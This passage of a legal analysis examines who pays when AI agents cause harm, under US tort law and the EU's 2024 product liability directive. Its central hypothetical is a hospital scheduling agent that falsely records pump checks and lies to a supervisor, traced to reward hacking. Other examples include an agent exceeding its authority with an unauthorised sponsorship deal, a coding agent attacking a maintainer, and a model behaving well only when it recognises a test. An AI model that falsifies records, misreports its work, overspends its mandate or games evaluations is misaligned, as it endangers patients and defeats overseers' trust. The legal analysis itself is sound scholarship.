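*Benavides v. Tesla* is a good example of such a division. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The claims that went to trial were for defective design and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden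 the car's cruise control.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said after the trial that it would appeal.

McGee had settled and was not a defendant at the trial, but the jury could still assign him two thirds of the fault. The pump-check patient has sued only the developer, and in many states the jury could likewise assign some of the fault to the hospital. The patient should seriously consider suing both.

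The hospital has a better excuse than McGee, who stopped watching the road. The supervisor asked whether technicians had checked every pump and received a false answer, and the hospital had told the agent to report missed checks. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts use the log to find where an agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of its examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. On that approach, the pump agent first departed from its task when it made the first false entry, which suggests that the developer is responsible.

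The answer would be different if the hospital had given the agent a vague goal and no limits. In another example from the paper, an operator reportedly let a coding agent publish blog posts without review, and it attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. A jury could reasonably put much of the blame on that operator.

### The hospital's settings and the developer's warnings

In the pump-check example, the hospital wrote the system prompt but did not alter the model or the harness. Suppose its prompt had also included the sentence "No work order may stay open at the end of a shift." The developer would blame that sentence, and an expert could test this by replaying the orders without it. If false entries fell from 60 to 20, the sentence would account for about two-thirds of them.

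The developer's share of the blame isn't simply the other 33%, because the safer harness would still have prevented 90% of the false entries. The 67% and 90% add up to more than 100% because many false entries needed both the sentence and the weak harness. Experts can measure how much each change would have helped, but the jury has to decide how blameworthy each party was. The developer would also have to explain why it sold a harness that one ordinary sentence could make so dangerous.

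The developer's manual may have told hospitals to verify the agent's entries. That warning would help the developer, but under a comment to the 1998 Restatement, warnings do not replace a reasonably safe design. The comment makes sense here because a hospital that verified every entry by hand would have little use for the agent.

A specific alert would be a better defence. If the harness had alerted the supervisor that 40 pumps had no technician assigned, and the supervisor had dismissed the message, the hospital's share of the fault would rise sharply. The developer might call the dismissal a superseding cause, but that argument usually fails when the lapse was foreseeable, and busy supervisors can be expected to dismiss alerts, especially when the agent has just reported that everything is fine.

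### Components from other companies

If the developer had licensed its model from another company, it could not defend itself against the patient by blaming the supplier. A company that sells a finished product is generally liable for defects in its parts, and can then try to recover money from whoever made them. Under the 1998 Restatement, the supplier is liable to the injured person if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the product defective. The supplier of a sound general-purpose model might therefore avoid liability if it had no role in integrating the model into the pump agent. The patient would prefer a law like the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which would authorise joint and several liability along the supply chain, so that the patient could collect the whole award from any liable company.

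The pump agent has no such supplier, but its developer can still blame the pump's manufacturer. But parts wear out even in sound products, which is why hospitals check them. If the pump was also defective, both companies could be liable.

### The defence that no one could have known

AB 316 still allows the developer to argue that it could not have foreseen the deception. That defence should be weak against the claim about the harness, because the developer could understand why a safety check needs a signature without foreseeing deception. It is stronger against the claim about the scoring rule, where the developer's knowledge of reward hacking matters.

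### Where jurors put the blame

Even if the judge rejects all these defences, jurors may still find the agent blameworthy. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user told it to make money. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. When the user had specifically ordered the hacking, they rated the user at 82 and the AI at 62. When a further experiment added the developer to the story, participants rated the user as less of a cause, but their rating of the AI did not fall.

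The pump agent resembles the AI that chose its own means, because the hospital set the task and the agent chose to make false entries. Jurors may therefore see the agent as the main cause of the injury, although the verdict form will not list it.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) studied what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four cases involving a $100,000 loss, such as one in which an AI agent deleted a shop's data while fixing a neighbour's website. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that had built and deployed the AI, and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

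Of the 190 participants who passed the checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one. The AI received some blame in 97 judgments. In 71 of these (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user when the AI was no longer an option. One participant had given the AI 15% of the blame. Without that option, the participant raised the victim's share from 10% to 25% and the user's from 35% to 45%, and lowered the company's from 40% to 30%.

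The 73% figure may overstate the problem, because it rests on the assumption that the company should absorb all of the AI's share. Dividing that share among everyone else in proportion would also have increased the shares of the victim and the user. By that standard, blame shifted to the victim or user in 26 of 95 judgments (27%). Some participants did the opposite. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden".

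The experiment has limits. The participants had university degrees, worked online and read one paragraph about each case. They heard no witnesses or lawyers and did not deliberate. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the shift in blame may have come from being asked again. In all four cases the victim had contributed to the loss. The pump-check patient did nothing wrong, so blame is more likely to move to the hospital than to the patient.

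### What the shift would do to the patient's award

Suppose the patient's losses are $2 million, and jurors privately blame the developer for 40%, the hospital for 35% and the agent for 25%. They then have to assign the agent's 25% elsewhere. The last two columns show how much the patient could collect from the developer under different state rules.

| Where the agent's 25% goes | Developer / hospital / patient | If each party pays only its own share | If the developer is jointly liable |
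|---|---|---|---|
| All to the developer | 65 / 35 / 0 | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| In proportion to the other shares | 53 / 47 / 0 | $1.07 million | $2 million |
| All to the hospital | 40 / 60 / 0 | $0.8 million | $2 million |
| 15 points to the hospital, 10 to the patient | 40 / 50 / 10 | $0.8 million | $1.8 million |

Where each party pays only its own share, the same view of the facts could cost the patient half a million dollars, unless the patient also sued the hospital and could collect from it. A legal cap on damages against hospitals could make that difficult. California applies joint liability to economic losses such as medical costs, but separate shares to pain and suffering. In the few states that keep the rule of contributory negligence, a negligence claim would fail on the facts in the last row, because a patient with any share of the fault would receive nothing.

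Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the patient when blame shifts to the hospital, but not when it shifts to the patient. Jurors who know the rule might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The researchers tested this by explaining different rules to participants and showing them what each party would pay. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who paid, as did 3 of 131 in the comparison group. However, one participant raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, the minimum for making it pay for everything.

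The patient's lawyers can reduce the risk without any change in the law. A participant who gave 65% of the fault to the data-deleting AI saw no reason to blame its maker separately, because the maker "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Jurors may react the same way if a lawyer spends the trial calling the pump agent a liar. It would be safer to focus on the people who wrote the scoring rule and left out the signature, and to ask the judge to instruct jurors that the agent is a product whose behaviour is part of what they are judging.

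## Trying the same case under the European Union's new directive

Suppose the hospital in the invented pump-check example is in Germany and buys the agent in early 2027. The patient would sue under the German law that implements the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a product liability directive from 1985. A judge would decide the case without a jury and would usually appoint the technical expert, so the American dispute over admitting expert testimony would mostly disappear.

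### Dates and national laws

The new directive applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text applied only to products marketed after 9 December and kept the old rules only for those marketed before that day, so neither directive covered a product that first went on sale on the 9th. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap.

Directives take effect through national laws, and member states have until 9 December to bring theirs into force. At least four of the 27 had passed a law by early December, and the real number may be higher because published reports give no full count for that month. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having passed laws, and another twelve states as having drafts. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's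 *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

Some countries will be late in putting the directive into national law. Sweden's proposed starting date for its new law is 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). An injured person in these countries generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though judges have to read existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

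The directive's starting date is hard to apply to software. A product reaches the market when a company first supplies it in the EU, so if the developer had sold the same version to another European hospital in October 2026, it could argue that the old rules apply. A later update would bring the agent under the new rules if it was a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change to what the product does that makes it more dangerous and that the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment. An AI system's continued learning can also amount to a substantial modification.

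### Software as a product

The directive lists software among the products it covers. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that help courts interpret the binding articles, add that this applies whether the software runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. They name AI systems and treat the developer as the manufacturer. The German patient would therefore not need to rely on *Garcia* or argue that a particular function of the agent is a product.

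A weak version of the argument from *Winter*, the mushroom encyclopedia case, is still available. Under the recitals, neither information nor the content of an e-book is a product, so the developer could argue that a false maintenance record is only information. But the patient is complaining about the software that wrote the record, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". The argument would be stronger for the developer of a chatbot that wrongly described a mushroom as edible.

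Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds an open model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects.

The directive may also cover some systems that a developer never sells. It applies to products that a business puts into service by using them for the first time in the EU, and its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. It might therefore cover a research agent that injured someone while running on a developer's computers in Dublin, whereas American strict liability probably would not. The developer would argue that testing a prototype is not putting a product into service, and the directive's wording allows either reading.

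### The safety that people are entitled to expect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. Its recitals make this an objective standard based on the public at large, so the expectations of the supervisor or the patient do not decide the case. This standard resembles the American consumer-expectations test, but it applies to complicated designs as well as simple ones.

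The court has to consider all the circumstances. The directive names several, including:

- the product's design, presentation and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use, which can include careless use;
- the effects of other products used with it, such as the pumps;
- any ability to keep learning after release;
- the safety rules that apply to it, and any recall;
- the needs of its intended users;
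- any failure to prevent damage, if that was the product's purpose.

The pump agent's weights have not changed since the sale, so the developer would argue that the factor about learning is irrelevant. But the recital on this factor is broader, and a manufacturer that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" would remain liable for harm under it. The patient could argue that this includes behaviour the model learned in training. That seems reasonable, since it would be odd to hold a developer liable for what its model learned at the hospital but not for what it learned from the developer's own scoring rule.

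The last factor may help the patient most. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and an agent that certifies checks nobody did is a little like an alarm that shows a green light with no battery inside. The developer would argue that it sold scheduling software and that preventing overdoses is the technicians' job. But the hospital also relied on the agent to report missed checks, which is a safety function.

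The patient does not have to prove that a safer design was available, and a court cannot find a product defective solely because a better one exists. The expert's replays would still help the court judge how much safety people could expect, because they show that the rate of false entries falls from 3% to 0.3% when the harness requires a signature or a pump reading.

A successful claim could also help later claimants more than it would in the United States. A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The recitals appear to be aimed at devices such as pacemakers, but the same reasoning could apply to AI models, whose copies are more alike than pacemakers are.

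### Making the developer disclose its evidence

Many European countries have nothing like American discovery. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The false entries, the agent's answer to the supervisor and the overdose should easily make this claim plausible.

A disclosure order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing. It can also require the developer to present technical material in a form people can understand. Under the recitals, disclosure can include documents that the defendant has to create by compiling or classifying material it already has. If a developer held the relevant test results, it might have to produce a table of every test in which its agent made a false entry.

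It is less clear whether the patient's side could run the model. The developer has the weights, so a court could treat them as evidence, but it might decide that a report on the developer's own replays was enough. A patient who sues only the developer would need German procedural rules to get the hospital's logs, because the directive requires disclosure only from the parties to the case and leaves evidence from third parties to national law.

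National laws also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order parties to compile new documents. Finland's draft covers only existing evidence and rules out fines for disobeying an order.

A developer that withholds evidence takes a large risk even without fines, because the court must presume that its product was defective. Unlike the American federal rule on lost electronic records, the European rule does not require a finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. But it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help the claimant if the developer deleted the model before anyone was hurt.

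### The five presumptions

The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the defect or the causal link in five situations.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes | Prospects in the pump-check case |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect | Good if the developer withholds its scoring program or test results |
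| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | Doubtful, at least until more of the AI Act applies |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances | Defect | Arguable |
| The product is defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | Causal link | Fairly good |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Depends on the judge |

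The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. Forty false safety records look like a malfunction to most people, but the patient would also have to show that the records caused the overdose, which is the point the developer disputes most.

The patient would no longer have to prove that the agent is a product, that the developer was careless, that a safer design was available or that anyone could have foreseen the false entries. As under the American consumer-expectations test, the patient would not have to prove deception either.

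The developer can rebut every presumption. It could rebut a presumed defect by showing that the agent was as safe as the public could expect, or that the safety rule it broke did not concern false records. It could rebut a presumed causal link by using the hospital's history to show that staff often connected overdue pumps anyway, or by proving that the pump's part had worn out only after a technician would have checked it.

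These presumptions matter more in Germany than they would in the United States because the German standard of proof is considerably higher. An American claimant needs a probability above 50%, but a German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true. On the earlier invented figures, the safer harness had a 61% chance of preventing the injury at a cautious hospital. At that probability, the patient could win in the United States but lose in Germany. If the German judge presumes causation because it is likely, the patient wins there too.

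At the less cautious hospital, there was only a 39% chance that the patient would have avoided the injury without the false entry, so an American claimant would probably lose. A German patient might still win through the presumption about typical harm, but would first have to persuade the court that an overdose is typical of this defect. The directive's recitals tell courts to rely mainly on similar cases. Hardly any involve AI agents, but hospitals have long experience of what goes wrong when nobody checks a pump. If the presumption applies, the developer would probably have to prove that the false entry did not cause the overdose, and a 61% chance that the injury would have happened anyway may not convince the judge.

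### Whether the presumptions solve the problem of opaque systems

Supporters of the directive can point out that its drafters clearly had AI in mind. The recitals list machine learning as one factor that can make a case complex. Another is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but does not have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the system cause it.

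The directive does not define "excessive" or "likely", so national judges must still decide what each means, and two judges could disagree about the same agent. The wording may also differ between countries, since Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding language. A developer could challenge such laws, because the directive generally forbids states to be more or less generous than its text. The Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the meaning for all member states, but only after a suitable case reaches it, which may take years.

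The objection is right about this presumption, and good evidence can make the presumption harder for the claimant to rely on. If the developer hands over the model and an expert replays 2,000 orders in a week, the developer can argue that proof was not excessively difficult. The patient would then have to prove the defect using the replays. That is a reasonable result, though it may seem unfair to a patient who cannot afford the expert.

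The presumption is also limited in scope. It could be very useful for the claim that the scoring rule taught the agent to falsify records, which is hard to prove even with access to the model's internal workings. But the weakest parts of the patient's case are what the hospital would have done with an overdue pump and when a part wore out. Neither depends on understanding the AI system, and a judge might see them as ordinary gaps in the evidence. The patient should therefore rely first on the presumption about typical harm, which does not require showing that proof is excessively difficult.

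### The developer's defences

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. That defence fails if the product was still within the manufacturer's control and the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. The pump agent's developer therefore kept control if it could have sent the hospital an update, even though it has not changed the agent since the sale. The directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates.

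The development-risk defence is also available if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. The defence is narrower than the American state-of-the-art argument because it does not excuse a discoverable defect merely because nobody knew how to fix it. A developer that knew its agent sometimes falsified records could not use this defence, even if it had no training method to stop the behaviour.

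The pump agent's developer would probably fail on the facts. Researchers had published work on reward hacking, including the tests by Højmark and colleagues, months before the directive began to apply. A few thousand replays would also have revealed the false entries.

The defence is more plausible for a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Its developer could say that no available evaluation would have exposed the defect. But a developer that can update its model still controls it, and the directive refers to knowledge during the period of control as well as at the time of sale. If real customers' logs showed false entries six months later, the developer could have discovered the defect then. The directive joins the two times with "or", so a developer might argue that it can choose the earlier one, but that reading would defeat much of the purpose of including the later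 period.

Countries may abolish this defence. Freeman and colleagues list nine that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, while Finland's draft leaves it out.

### Covered losses and the hospital's share of the blame

The directive compensates people, not companies. It covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
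- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own. The pump-check patient can recover medical costs and lost earnings, and German law also allows compensation for pain and suffering. The hospital cannot use the directive to recover the cost of rechecking its pumps, and a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to recover its own costs either.

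The patient's biggest advantage over an American claimant may be the rule on shared fault. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to an injured person when a third party also contributed to the harm. If a court thought the hospital was 60% to blame for the hypothetical $2 million loss, the patient could still collect all $2 million from the developer, which could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. In an American state where each party pays only its own share, the developer would owe $800,000. Only the patient's own fault could reduce the award, and this patient did nothing wrong. A contract between the developer and the hospital cannot limit what the developer owes the patient.

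### The AI Act and the abandoned liability directive

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, and breaching it could trigger the directive's presumption that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules. The Act requires high-risk systems to have automatic logging and human oversight, among other things. The directive's recitals mention a product that cannot log its operation as the law requires. This comes close to what *Acting with AI* proposed for missing logs, but it applies only where the law requires logging.

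Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A patient injured in 2027 normally could not rely on them. The pump agent may not be high-risk, because it schedules maintenance and does not treat anyone. Even if it is, the patient would have to show that the breached rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm. A rule on human oversight would fit well, since a technician's signature is a simple form of oversight.

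Complying with the Act would not by itself protect the developer. The defence about legal requirements applies only if obeying the law caused the defect, and no rule required the agent to close work orders without a signature.

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The withdrawal does little to weaken the patient's claim against the developer. It matters more for a claim that the hospital used the agent carelessly, and for companies and people whose losses fall outside the product rules, because those claims depend on national fault law.

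Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. The new product liability directive already makes manufacturers pay for injuries like the patient's. Her proposal would extend liability to testing and development, which could cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. However, the Act mainly sets duties and fines, and the fines do not compensate the injured person.
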